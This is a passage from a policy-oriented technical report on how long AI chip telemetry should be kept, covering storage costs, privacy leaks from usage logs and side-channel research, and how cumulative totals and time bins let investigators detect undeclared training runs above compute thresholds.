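| Nine signals, hourly bins | 315 GB | $95 | $4 |
| Nine signals once a minute, uncompressed | 7.6 TB | $2,300 | $90 |
| Nine signals once a second, at 1.37 bytes | 39 TB | $12,000 | $470 |
| Nine signals once a second, uncompressed | 454 TB | $136,000 | $5,400 |
| Every kernel, at Tencent's rate | 32–315 PB | $9–95 million | $0.4–4 million |
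| Current waveform, reduced 256-fold | 246 PB | $74 million | $3 million |
| Current waveform, full rate | 63,000 PB | $19 billion | $760 million |

Running the chips costs far more than storing a once-a-second log of their usage. If each chip draws 700 watts all year and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the fleet's power bill is about $49 million. Storing the compressed log for a year costs about a four-thousandth of that. Both costs grow in proportion to the number of chips, so the ratio is the same for a fleet of any size. A regulator overseeing ten million chips would collect 3.9 PB a year and pay about $1.2 million to store it.

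### Copies, indexes and hashes

A log that might serve as evidence needs more than one copy. Each Gorilla installation wrote its data to disk in triplicate, and Facebook ran two independent installations in different regions, for six copies in all. Six copies of the example fleet's compressed log would take 233 TB and cost about $70,000 a year in ordinary storage. The actual cost would be somewhat lower, because cloud providers' prices already include some duplication.

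The software also needs an index to find one chip's power readings. A badly designed index can be larger than the data. Gorilla's temporary files attach a 4-byte identifier to every reading, nearly quadrupling the size of a 1.37-byte reading. Every two hours, Gorilla copies the readings into permanent files that group them by signal, with one identifier per group. At one reading a second, each group holds 7,200 readings, so the identifier adds almost nothing to the size of each reading.

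Integrity checks can take more storage than the log itself. An operator can recompute hashes from the readings instead of storing them, but it must keep the random numbers that prevent others from guessing the readings from the hashes. Random numbers can't be compressed. If every reading has its own 16-byte random number, these add 454 TB to a 39 TB log.

The operator could avoid this by deriving each day's random numbers from a single secret key and storing only the key. It could also hash an hour of one chip's readings together, with a single random number. Even storing both the hashes and the random numbers would take only 42 GB a year for the fleet. But the operator would then have to reveal the whole hour of readings to prove what the chip did in one second.

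### Memory on the chip

Storage is much scarcer inside the chip, where an investigator would most want to keep records because the operator cannot easily reach them. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, and each of Petrie's scattered security blocks is limited to 40,000 transistors. Even a block used entirely for memory could hold only about 830 bytes, which is enough for a running total but too little for a history.

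FlexHEG's guarantee processor could have a separate memory chip inside its enclosure, large enough for the months of logs that Petrie and Aarne want. At 1.37 bytes a reading, one AI chip's nine signals take about 1.1 MB a day, or 97 MB for three months. Even small flash chips, which keep their contents when the power goes off, can hold that.

With only 16 MB of storage, the designers would need retention tiers. That would hold 15 days of second-by-second readings or about five years of hourly bins. The cumulative total would need only 16 bytes, because each new figure could overwrite the last.

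Flash also wears out, often after 100,000 rewrites or fewer. A processor that saved its total to the same spot every second would reach 100,000 rewrites in 28 hours. If it saved once an hour, that would take more than 11 years, but a power cut could erase up to an hour of the count.

The GPU's main memory is no substitute, even at 192 GB on each of Lablup's B200s, because it loses its contents without power and the operator's own programs constantly write to it.

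Weight snapshots are far too big to keep on the chip, so Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chip send each one to ordinary storage that the operator controls and keep only a hash in protected memory. Alternatively, the chip could send the signed hash to a server that the investigator trusts, and stop work until the server confirms receipt. Keeping the hash on the chip suits data centres that have no outside connection. In one calculation, Shavit assumes a snapshot every ten days, so a chip would collect about 37 hashes a year. At 32 bytes each, they take up just over a kilobyte.

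The same split would work for telemetry. A chip that kept one hash for each hour of readings would need 280 kilobytes a year, and the operator could store the readings themselves on its own cheap disks.

### Whether volume forces early deletion

Readings taken once a second are small enough to keep for years, and several computing centres already do so. Oak Ridge collects about 1 TB of raw data a day. It moves this data off its fastest systems within a week, then keeps it in a slower store for five years and on tape indefinitely. Its most refined summaries, at about 10 MB a day, stay in the fast database for five years. Oak Ridge's tiers are much like those proposed for AI chips, except that they limit how quickly staff can get at the detail, not how long it is kept.

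NERSC, a US Department of Energy centre, also aims to keep its monitoring data forever, partly to predict failures, according to the *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) describes how the Polaris supercomputer sends GPU readings to permanent storage every five seconds. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) contains GPU readings taken ten times a second. At that rate, the example fleet's compressed log would need about 390 TB a year, which is still less than the uncompressed log at one reading a second.

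A year of Fleet Intelligence's minute-by-minute readings from 100,000 GPUs would take about 84 TB uncompressed, even with 100 signals per GPU. Disk space alone is therefore unlikely to explain NVIDIA's default retention period of 365 days.

Facebook reduced its older data both to save space and to speed up searches. According to Facebook's *Beringei*, a query covering a few thousand signals took tens of seconds on the company's earlier disk-based database, which was too slow for automatic alarms. An investigator can wait longer, and one computer reading a gigabyte a second could go through a full year of the example fleet's compressed logs in about 11 hours.

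A rich operator could afford to archive kernel traces for a year, but few regulators would want to pay for several copies. Most would probably keep statistical summaries and a sample of the full traces. No one could archive continuous waveforms at the full rate. Frequent copies of everything in the chips' memory are also impractical, since a single copy from 100,000 B200s would take about 19 PB. An investigator would have to discard most of this data within minutes or never record it.

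A rule that deletes second-by-second counters after a few weeks therefore needs a reason other than storage, such as the risk that those counters could reveal secrets.

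## What detailed logs expose about companies and users

Companies probably worry most about competitors reading their usage logs. A thief, a foreign intelligence service or an inspector's employee who looks further than the inspection allows could also misuse them. What any of these readers could learn depends largely on how detailed the log is. In the table, "demonstrated" means that researchers have recovered the information in an experiment, and "inferred" means that it follows from what the record contains.

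| Record | What an unauthorised reader could learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One total per chip | Fleet size, average use, approximate spending | Inferred |
| Daily or hourly bins | Start, length and size of a training run, failures, likely release timing, customer demand | Inferred |
| Readings once a second | Duration of a training iteration, hints of model size and of how chips share the work | Inferred |
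| Power and temperature, seven times a second | Family and some design details of small public models | Demonstrated |
| Electrical or radio signals, sampled up to 20 billion times a second | A model's layer-by-layer design, some parameters of a small network | Demonstrated |
| A language model's internal routing choices | Users' text | Demonstrated |

### Totals and daily activity

A list of cumulative totals has one entry per chip, so its length gives the size of the fleet. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 10,000 chips cost about $175 million a year. The totals also show how heavily the chips are used. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second all year performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a fleet that averages half of that is idle half the time or running slowly. Outsiders can often estimate a large site's size from its power supply, but would find it much harder to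 estimate how much of it the company uses.

An operator that saves each chip's cumulative total once a day and keeps every copy has a daily log, because subtracting one day's total from the next gives the computation done in between. Cumulative totals are coarse only if each new total overwrites the last or if the operator saves them far apart in time.

Daily bins show when a large training run began and ended. Suppose 10,000 chips run at nearly full load for 60 days and then switch to a mix of smaller jobs. A competitor could guess that the main phase of training is over and that a release may follow within months. The competitor could also multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run to get about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which hints at how ambitious the model is.

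Hourly bins also show interruptions. If all 10,000 chips go idle for three hours and then resume, something probably broke. A run that stops for good after 20 days may have failed, and investors would pay to know that early. For chips that serve customers, hourly bins show how demand changes over the day and how fast it grows from month to month.

Nobody appears to have tested how well an outsider can predict a release date from such a log, but the concern is old. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) warned that the power profiles of factories and data centres may reveal the state of the business to competitors, and those profiles come from a single meter for the whole site.

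### Readings once a second

Training repeats one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, the model processes a batch of data, the chips work out how each parameter should change, and an "optimizer update" applies the changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update shows up as a brief, deep dip in a GPU's power draw. Power readings taken once a second could show how long an iteration takes if it takes more than about two seconds.

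A competitor could estimate the size of the model from the length of an iteration. For each token, or word fragment, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward pass takes about twice as many, which makes about six in all. If 10,000 chips take ten seconds per iteration at the assumed speed, they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the model would have about 400 billion parameters. But the competitor would have to guess the batch size, and guessing double the true size would halve the estimate. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate covers only those.

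Memory readings may also reveal how the operator divided the model among the chips. Chips that hold the same part of a model tend to use similar amounts of memory and pause at the same moments, so grouping them by these patterns could show how many parts the model was split into.

These are inferences, but researchers have recovered some design details from similar readings. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, seven times a second. Any ordinary user of the machine can access these readings. From two minutes of data, they identified which of four families a language model belonged to with 89% average accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the largest family. They also identified the number of layers in models from one family, and the number of attention heads in models from another, with 100% accuracy.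 Layers and attention heads are the repeated building blocks of such models.

A competitor's task would be harder. All eight language models were public, none had more than about three billion parameters, and the classifier had been trained on dozens of recordings of each. For the layers, it had only two options. A secret model with a new design would not be among the models it was trained to recognize. But some differences between the models developed slowly, such as how quickly the GPU warmed up over the two minutes, so readings once a second would probably still capture them.

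Counters other than power and temperature can also reveal what a customer is running. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Veiled Pathways, which identified the language model another customer was running on the same GPU from the rate at which data moved between the GPU and its host computer.

### Whether basic counters preserve privacy

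Rahman and Tajdari recorded all of these signals among their nine counters. They call the counters "privacy-preserving" because the readings involve no access to a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (design settings such as the number of layers). Gargiulo and Kulp use the same term for GPU telemetry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly defines confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access.

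The counters contain none of these things, but Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred the number of layers, a hyperparameter, from only two of the nine signals. Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier can tell training from other work because the readings carry information about what the chip is doing, which a company may also consider secret.

By a rough calculation, a log that records nine signals every second from a busy chip serving users holds too little information for any method to reconstruct their conversations. Facebook's compression stored each reading in 1.37 bytes, and at that size nine readings carry about 100 bits. Such a chip might process 1,000 tokens a second, which leaves about a tenth of a bit per token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes nearly 18 bits, and although ordinary text is fairly predictable, it still needs far more than a tenth of a bit per token.

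Many business secrets can be recorded in only a few bits. Whether a chip is training a model takes one bit, a release date within the next year takes about nine, and the number of layers in a model takes perhaps seven. A log that records no content still has ample room for facts like these.

Personal facts can be just as small. A user's age takes about seven bits, and Fu and colleagues used a GPU's power draw to predict the ages of synthetic users better than a guess from the general spread of ages would. The language models they studied carry a compressed numerical memory of a user's earlier conversation from one request to the next. An observer with an ordinary account read the power draw of a whole NVIDIA A100 every 20 milliseconds, without seeing the private text or the answers.

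The observer in that experiment knew which model was running, could submit the same public requests repeatedly against a stored conversation, and had reference conversations for calibration. Fu and colleagues also ran the service themselves. A log with one reading a second would hold a fiftieth as many power readings, taken while many users' requests overlapped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary usage logs expose individuals, but it does show that power readings alone can depend on who the user is.

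### Signals that a usage log leaves out

The most serious leaks come from signals that basic counters do not record. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered the detailed layout and hyperparameters of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Their sensor cost $3, but it had to be right beside the cable.

Distance is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up radio emissions from five high-end consumer GPUs from up to 6 metres away, and showed that the attack also works through walls. They identified the number and types of a model's layers with 97.6% accuracy, and each layer's settings with 94.0%. Unlike Chaudhuri and colleagues, they reconstructed models their system had not seen before. They recorded GPUs running finished models, not training new ones,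 and did not try to recover parameters.

Parameters are harder to steal. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extracted parameters from a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board, with a probe placed directly over the chip. They also recorded an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, from a metre away and through glass. In that test they could narrow down single parameters of a one-billion-parameter language model, but only with two million recordings and the assumption that they already knew seven neighbouring parameters. They conclude that extracting a full model remains difficult and that the attack from a distance is not yet practical.

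A reading once a second contains far too little of these signals for such attacks, but a recording from an investigator's own probe might contain enough. Gargiulo and Kulp put their current probe in the same place as Maia and colleagues' sensor, so a thief who obtained the raw recording could look for the model's design in it. Gargiulo and Kulp can still recognise training at a reduced rate of about 39,000 samples a second, but nobody appears to have tested whether reducing the rate that far protects the design.

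Kernel traces, such as those Tencent collects to find faults, list named kernels in a sequence that comes close to describing the model's layers, so inferring the layers takes no clever analysis.

Logs of which parts of a model processed each token can expose users' text, even if the logs contain no text. Many language models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer has many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, which picks four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. They recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the expert selections alone.

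They started from a complete and accurate list of expert selections, so their result does not show that anyone can obtain such a list from outside the machine. They also needed text and matching lists from the same model to train their decoder, and did not measure how well the decoder works when some layers are missing. But they estimate that expert selections carry up to 206 bits per token, about two thousand times as much as the one-second counters in the calculation above. They advise against logging expert selections unless the operator protects them as carefully as the text itself, and these selections are unnecessary in a usage log.

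### What smart meters show about bin width

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the exposure from AI chip logs falls as the bins get wider, but several teams have measured this for electricity meters, which record a whole household's energy use over time.

Eibl and Engel (2015), in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, found that software starts to get worse at detecting a household's use of an appliance when the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance is on. A kettle that runs for three minutes becomes harder to detect with intervals longer than 90 seconds. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023) fits this pattern. On average, the detection score fell by almost 0.1 when readings went from every minute to every 30 minutes, but for kettles the best method's score fell by 0.2.

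If the same rule holds for chips, a ten-second training iteration would start to disappear in bins wider than five seconds, and a three-hour failure in bins wider than 90 minutes. A 60-day run would remain visible in bins of up to a month. Switching from one-second to one-hour bins would therefore hide the hints about a model's design but do almost nothing to hide when the run took place.

In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) collected a year of data from 1,589 households in Upper Austria, of which 1,208 had records complete enough to use. They tried to predict eight facts about each household, such as whether more than two people lived there, from a single week of readings. They repeated this with the readings grouped into bins ranging from 15 minutes to seven days.

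Accuracy fell in steps as the time bins got longer. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for household size was 0.57 with 15-minute bins and 0.54 with hourly ones. Most predictions got much worse between two hours and a day, and changed little between one day and seven. The size of the home remained partly predictable from coarse data, because a large home uses more electricity all week. Predicting whether a home had a swimming pool depended more on fine detail, such as pumps running in the evening.

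If a regulator had replaced 15-minute bins with hourly ones, these households would have gained almost no protection. Wider bins help only when they are wide enough to blur the pattern that reveals sensitive information, and they don't hide information that can be inferred from total usage.

The comparison with chips is imperfect for two reasons. A household meter adds up all the appliances, so an eavesdropper has to separate them first, while a chip log already has a separate record for each device. Daily bins also conceal much less about training runs, which last for weeks, than about household habits, which depend on the time of day.

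Chips that work in step create a further risk. If software reads 10,000 of them at slightly different moments within each second, a thief could line up the readings by their exact times and reconstruct changes that happen much faster than once a second. This is an inference, and the chips' power readings would limit the detail because they update only tens of times a second. Rounding all timestamps to the nearest second, as in the Marconi100 dataset (where it was done for other reasons), would make this much harder while removing little that an investigator needs.

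Chip logs may be safer than household data in one respect. Radovanovic and colleagues could train their software on hundreds of households whose details they knew, but a competitor has few examples of very large training runs apart from its own.

### Adding up chips and adding noise

Operators could reduce the exposure without deleting anything, for instance by storing one sum for many chips. The number of chips needed to protect privacy is an open question, as is the number of households when electricity meter readings are combined. *Two Is Not Enough* challenges a British industry body's finding that adding up two households' readings is sufficient.

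Adding up usage data from many households protects each one because their habits differ, which makes individual details hard to pick out. Chips in the same training run do the same thing at the same time, so adding up data from 10,000 of them gives a clearer picture of the run. Sums would therefore protect a small customer of a busy cloud provider but do little for a company that uses its whole cluster to train one model.

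Keeping group sums alongside individual totals also weakens the protection. Eibl and Engel, in separate work on meters, consider an adversary who knows both the group's sum at each moment and each meter's total for the period. A tiered scheme could easily keep the same combination, with an hourly sum for the fleet and a daily total for each chip. If the daily totals show that only one chip was used that day, the fleet's hourly sums are that chip's hourly log. Summing also makes the logs much less useful to an investigator, because a fleet-wide sum doesn't show which chips worked together.

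Another option is to add random noise to the figures. Differential privacy measures how much protection this gives. A method of publishing figures is differentially private, with parameter ε, if adding or removing one chip's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the published figures reveal almost nothing about what that chip did. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A common method adds noise whose average size is the most that one chip could change the figure, divided by ε.

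For a single monthly total from 10,000 chips, with ε = 1, this noise averages only 0.01% of the fleet's capacity. But each additional figure about the same chip reveals a little more. Under the simplest accounting, the operator has to divide ε among all the figures it publishes. If it published a figure for each of the 720 hours in a month, the noise in each would average about 7% of the fleet's hourly capacity. If it published one for each of the month's 2.6 million seconds, the noise in each would average about 260 times the fleet's capacity per second. More careful accounting reduces these amounts, but noise still reduces accuracy far more in a detailed log than in a total.

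These figures are for hiding only one chip. To hide a run on 5,000 of the 10,000 chips from a competitor, the noise would have to average half the fleet's capacity, even in the monthly total, and it would then hide the run from an investigator too. Noise can therefore protect only the small customers in a log that an investigator uses to look for large training runs.

An operator that generated its own noise could choose values that lowered an embarrassing total. To prevent this, the operator would have to commit to the exact figures before someone else generated the noise.

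Removing customers' names from the logs takes less work. *Smart Grid Communications* (2011) describes separating infrequent meter readings, which stay linked to a customer, from the other data. An operator could likewise store its detailed logs under random chip numbers. This might shield small customers, but a reader could often guess which company ran 10,000 chips at full load for two months, because very few do.

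### Controlling who can read the log

Encrypting a log keeps all its detail but restricts who can read it. The operator can split the key between parties so that none of them can open the log alone. In the simplest version, one party holds a random number as long as the key, and the other holds the result of combining that number with the key. Neither share reveals anything about the key by itself, but the two together recover it.

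If the key to a log is split between two holders, either one can prevent the log from being opened by losing its share or refusing to hand it over. An operator that holds one of the shares can therefore block an investigation into its own conduct. It might be better to split the key among five holders, any three of whom could open the log, so that the operator has no veto. The operator would then have to trust that no three of the others would conspire against it. Using a separate key for each day would limit how much an investigator could see, since someone given the keys for March could not read the logs for April.

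Split keys cannot control what a reader does after opening the log. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* makes this point about electricity companies. Ordinary security separates legitimate users from attackers, but a legitimate recipient may also misuse the data, and encryption cannot prevent that.

Sealed analysis tries to prevent this exposure by keeping the log from the investigator. A program on protected computers reads the decrypted log and releases only an answer, such as whether the fleet trained a model above a legal threshold. Both sides inspect the program before it runs. The drawback is that the investigator can't browse the data for something unexpected, which is how investigators often find things.

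Even yes-or-no answers leak information if there are enough of them. Someone could find the exact second in a day when a job began with seventeen well-chosen questions, because each answer halves the possibilities. The two sides would have to agree on a limit to the number of questions. They would also have to keep outsiders away from the computers doing the analysis, because power readings can leak information too. In Fu and colleagues' work, an observer inferred ages from power readings even though NVIDIA's partitioning kept the user's data in a separate part of the GPU.

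Sealed analysis is also not ready for use between rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure as still to be built. It also treats the security of AI chips' protected features as an unsolved problem, partly because a state may not trust the chips' suppliers.

The crudest control is to turn the readings off. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA said operators should disable telemetry in security-sensitive settings, including GPUs shared by several customers and confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a customer's data from the cloud provider. That stops the leak, but the customers with the most to hide would then leave no detailed log. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest letting only administrators read the sensors, which would at least block other customers while the operator keeps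 the log.

### What early deletion still adds

Daily and hourly bins expose the timing of a model's release more clearly than any other secret, and deleting the detailed log after a few weeks does little to protect it. The timing is most valuable to competitors during training and in the months before release, when the newest part of the log still exists. The company may have announced the model by the time the operator deletes that part, so only restrictions on access can protect the secret while it matters.

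Deletion is more useful for secrets that last. Years of logs could show how a company's training methods improved, and design details may stay valuable after a release. Users' text and personal details can remain sensitive for decades. Deletion also protects against unpredictable changes that could expose even an encrypted log, such as a new government taking over the key shares or a better method of extracting information from old readings.

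Raw electrical recordings and expert selections, if anyone records them at all, should therefore be deleted as soon as an investigator has extracted what is needed. The case for deleting one-second counters early is less clear, because their demonstrated leaks involve small public models and a controlled test with synthetic users, and they can already be encrypted with a new key each day, split among several holders. If a company trusts the domestic authorities that hold the key shares, exposure alone is a weak reason to delete the counters after weeks instead of a year. The case for early deletion is much stronger between rival states, which may not agree on any key holders.

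## What totals and coarse time bins show about a past training run

Once an operator has deleted its detailed log, an investigator has only cumulative totals and, for some months, daily or hourly bins. The totals show whether a fleet did enough computation for a large training run. The bins also show when the computation happened, how fast it ran and when it was interrupted.

### Subtracting one total from the next

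The investigator takes each chip's total at the end of a period, subtracts its total at the start, and adds up the differences for all the chips. Take the earlier example of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. If the fleet trains a model for 30 days, each chip's total rises by

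10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP

and the fleet's total rises by 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The calculations for this fleet and its variants are this report's own.

If the chips did nothing else that quarter, the quarterly total would also be 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a fleet that answered users' requests for 90 days at a steady 13.3% utilisation would have the same total. Heim and colleagues note that, in general, one amount of computation could be a single training run, several small ones, or the everyday use of a finished model. A total above 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore weak evidence of a violation, since a busy fleet of this size performs that much computation about once a month, whatever the workload.

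Totals are more useful for ruling out a large training run. Heim and colleagues note that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on the compute used by any single job. If a fleet's totals rose by only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the operator cannot have trained a model above the threshold on those chips within that year.

If the 30-day run had started in mid-March, it would have added 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to each of two quarters, and neither quarter would have reached the threshold. The investigator should therefore add up neighbouring periods to catch runs that cross a boundary. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, training usually takes two to four months and is unlikely ever to take more than a year. Rolling five-quarter totals would cover any run of up to a year, whenever it started.

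A total can also be too small to account for the model a company says it trained. Investigators who know a model's size can estimate its training computation at six FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. If a company said it had trained such a model on a fleet whose totals rose by only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it must have used other chips as well, or the totals are wrong.

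### When the record holds hours instead of FLOP

Today's chips do not keep a lifetime count of FLOP, so an investigator would often have to start from hours of use. Erben and colleagues multiply four numbers:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed × duration × utilisation

Purchase records, data sheets and bills can supply the first three. Utilisation is harder to establish. It is usually between 20% and 60% when companies train language models. The example run used 7.2 million chip-hours, which is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.56 × 10²⁵ at 60%, so chip-hours alone are not enough to tell whether the run crossed the threshold.

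*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers use the same formula to report each customer's computation twice a year, either to the US agency that administers export controls or to accredited auditors. If nobody has measured utilisation, the provider would assume a default value. With a default of 40%, a customer who achieved 55% would have done 38% more computation than reported. A half-yearly total would hide the shape of the example run even more than a quarterly one, because steady use at 6.6% over the six months would give the same figure.

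Bills can also overstate chip use. Providers charge for some chips by the second or hour, but customers can reserve chips for days or months. A bill for a reservation shows only that the customer could have used the chips, so it gives an upper limit on use.

An investigator who assumes the wrong number format could also misestimate the computation by a factor of two, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format. This may overestimate the computation, which they consider safer than underestimating it.

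Even with a perfect FLOP counter, the operator and the investigator could disagree about whether a run was over the limit, because they could disagree about whether to count repeated computation. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes "model FLOP", which leave out this repetition, from "hardware FLOP", which include it. If the software repeated the whole forward pass, it would perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, and a counter reading of 1.04 × 10²⁵ would correspond to 7.8 × 10²⁴ model FLOP.

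A few pages explaining the operator's method, including the utilisation, number format and treatment of repeated operations, would help with all of these problems and make an old total much easier to interpret. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models describe one estimation method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, developers must keep records of how they made their estimates and notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer that never declared its run would probably not have written such an explanation.

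### What daily and hourly bins add

With daily bins, the training run and the steady service no longer look the same. In the training case, each chip's log shows about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day for 30 days and almost nothing for the other 60. In the steady case, it shows about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every day.

The bins therefore show the fleet's speed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement could limit speed directly by setting its threshold in FLOP per second instead of total FLOP. A quarterly total gives only the average speed over 90 days, which in the example is a third of the true speed during the run.

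The width of the bins limits how precisely the investigator can date the run. The run began in the first bin that contains activity and ended in the last, so a guess at the middle of either bin can be wrong by up to half its width. If *k* bins contain activity and each has width *w*, the run lasted at most *k* × *w* and, when *k* is at least two, more than (*k* − 2) × *w*. The table applies this to the 30-day run and assumes that the chips were idle before and after it.

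| Bin width | Largest error in the start time | Gap between shortest and longest possible run | Effect of a three-hour stop on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 hours | At least two empty bins |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 2 days | One day falls by 12.5% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 2 weeks | One week falls by 1.8% |
| 90 days, run within one bin | 45 days | 90 days | The quarter falls by about 0.4% |

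Simple reasoning can narrow these ranges. Suppose the first active day averages 10% utilisation and the following days average 40%. If the chips were idle before the job and ran at 40% as soon as it started, they ran for a quarter of the first day, so the job began at about 18:00. Even the quarterly total sets a minimum duration, because 10,000 chips at their theoretical peak would need 12 days to perform 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

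An investigator also wants to know how many chips were working at the same time. Suppose that no job on these chips can exceed 60% utilisation. A chip that averages 40% over a day must then have been working for at least two-thirds of that day. If all 10,000 chips have that average, at least 6,667 of them must have been working at the same time at some point. The same calculation with the quarterly average of 13.3% gives a minimum of only about 2,200. In both cases, the chips may have been working on different jobs.

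Interruptions are a better clue to whether chips were running one job. If 10,000 chips stop in the same hour and restart together, they may well have been, because separate jobs rarely fail at once. A power cut or planned maintenance could also stop them all, but the site should have a record of either. Failures are common enough to make this clue useful. Erben and colleagues report a GPU failure about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and estimate one every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

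Daily bins are too wide to show most short stops. A 20-minute stop cuts the example fleet's output by a third in an hourly bin but by only 1.4% in a daily one. Meta found that the training speed of Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so an investigator could not confidently tell a 1.4% fall from that normal variation.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for a whole run, such as the number of chips, their utilisation and the total running time, because logs from every GPU would be unwieldy. Those averages are enough to estimate the training computation of a run that the developer has declared. Nobody would have prepared them for an undeclared run, so the investigator would need the time bins for each chip to find out which chips took part.

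### Making the declared jobs add up

In compute accounting, an investigator compares the computation recorded for a fleet of chips with the jobs its operator has declared. Heim and colleagues introduced the term to mean estimating how much computation a cloud customer has used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also requires the declared jobs to account for nearly all of the total.

Suppose the example fleet averages 30% utilisation for a year, a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the operator's declared jobs add up to 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for a training run above the EU threshold.

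If the operator reports the totals honestly, this gap stays in the record for as long as the operator keeps them. Deleting the hourly bins doesn't remove it, and the operator can close it only by declaring more work. But the gap is a single number, which could come from one secret run, a thousand abandoned experiments, a customer's job that someone forgot to list, or errors in the estimates. Once the bins are gone, the investigator cannot tell from the fleet's total whether the missing work was done in one month or spread over the year.

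The method needs accurate figures. An error of 10% in the fleet's annual total would be 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as the gap. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, an error of just over 1% would be as large. Coarse time bins make such errors less of a problem. A hidden 30-day run on 10,000 of those chips would make up about 1.1% of the fleet's annual total, but about 13% of that month's total. Separate totals for each chip help in a similar way if the operator has to declare which chips ran each job.

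*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. At 60% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4.6 million chip-hours on the example chips. The operator of 10,000 chips would therefore have to account for about 95% of the year's 87.6 million chip-hours, including idle hours. With 100,000 chips, the figure would be 99.5%.

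*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three ways to do the accounts. The first converts declared work into the time it should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Here the investigator assumes that the operator used its chips efficiently, since otherwise the operator could blame poor engineering for chip-hours it spent on secret work. If the investigator assumes 50% utilisation, the declared example run explains only 5.76 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours, and an honest operator that achieved 40% could not account for the remaining fifth. If the investigator assumes 40% instead, an operator that secretly achieved 50% could use that fifth for other work. The working paper suggests basing the assumption on what good engineers achieve in practice and giving honest operators technical help to reach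 it.

The second way compares hardware operations with model operations. The investigator estimates the number of hardware operations from measurements such as power draw, and limits how many the operator may claim for each model operation. The third checks that the chips' detailed physical signals match the declared jobs, which requires fine-grained records.

In all three, the investigator also has to check that the declared jobs are real and as large as declared, for instance by re-running parts of the training. Otherwise, an operator could hide a secret run by exaggerating the size of a legitimate one.

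An unexplained gap would probably not justify a penalty by itself. For ambiguous findings like this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and partial penalties. A shutdown is of little use when the suspected run ended a year ago, so the early steps would matter most. If the gap is confined to certain chips and dates, the investigator could use them to decide which staff to interview and which project files to request.

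### How tightly power limits hidden computation

An operator could falsify a chip's own counters, so an investigator may prefer to estimate the number of operations from an outside electricity meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter.

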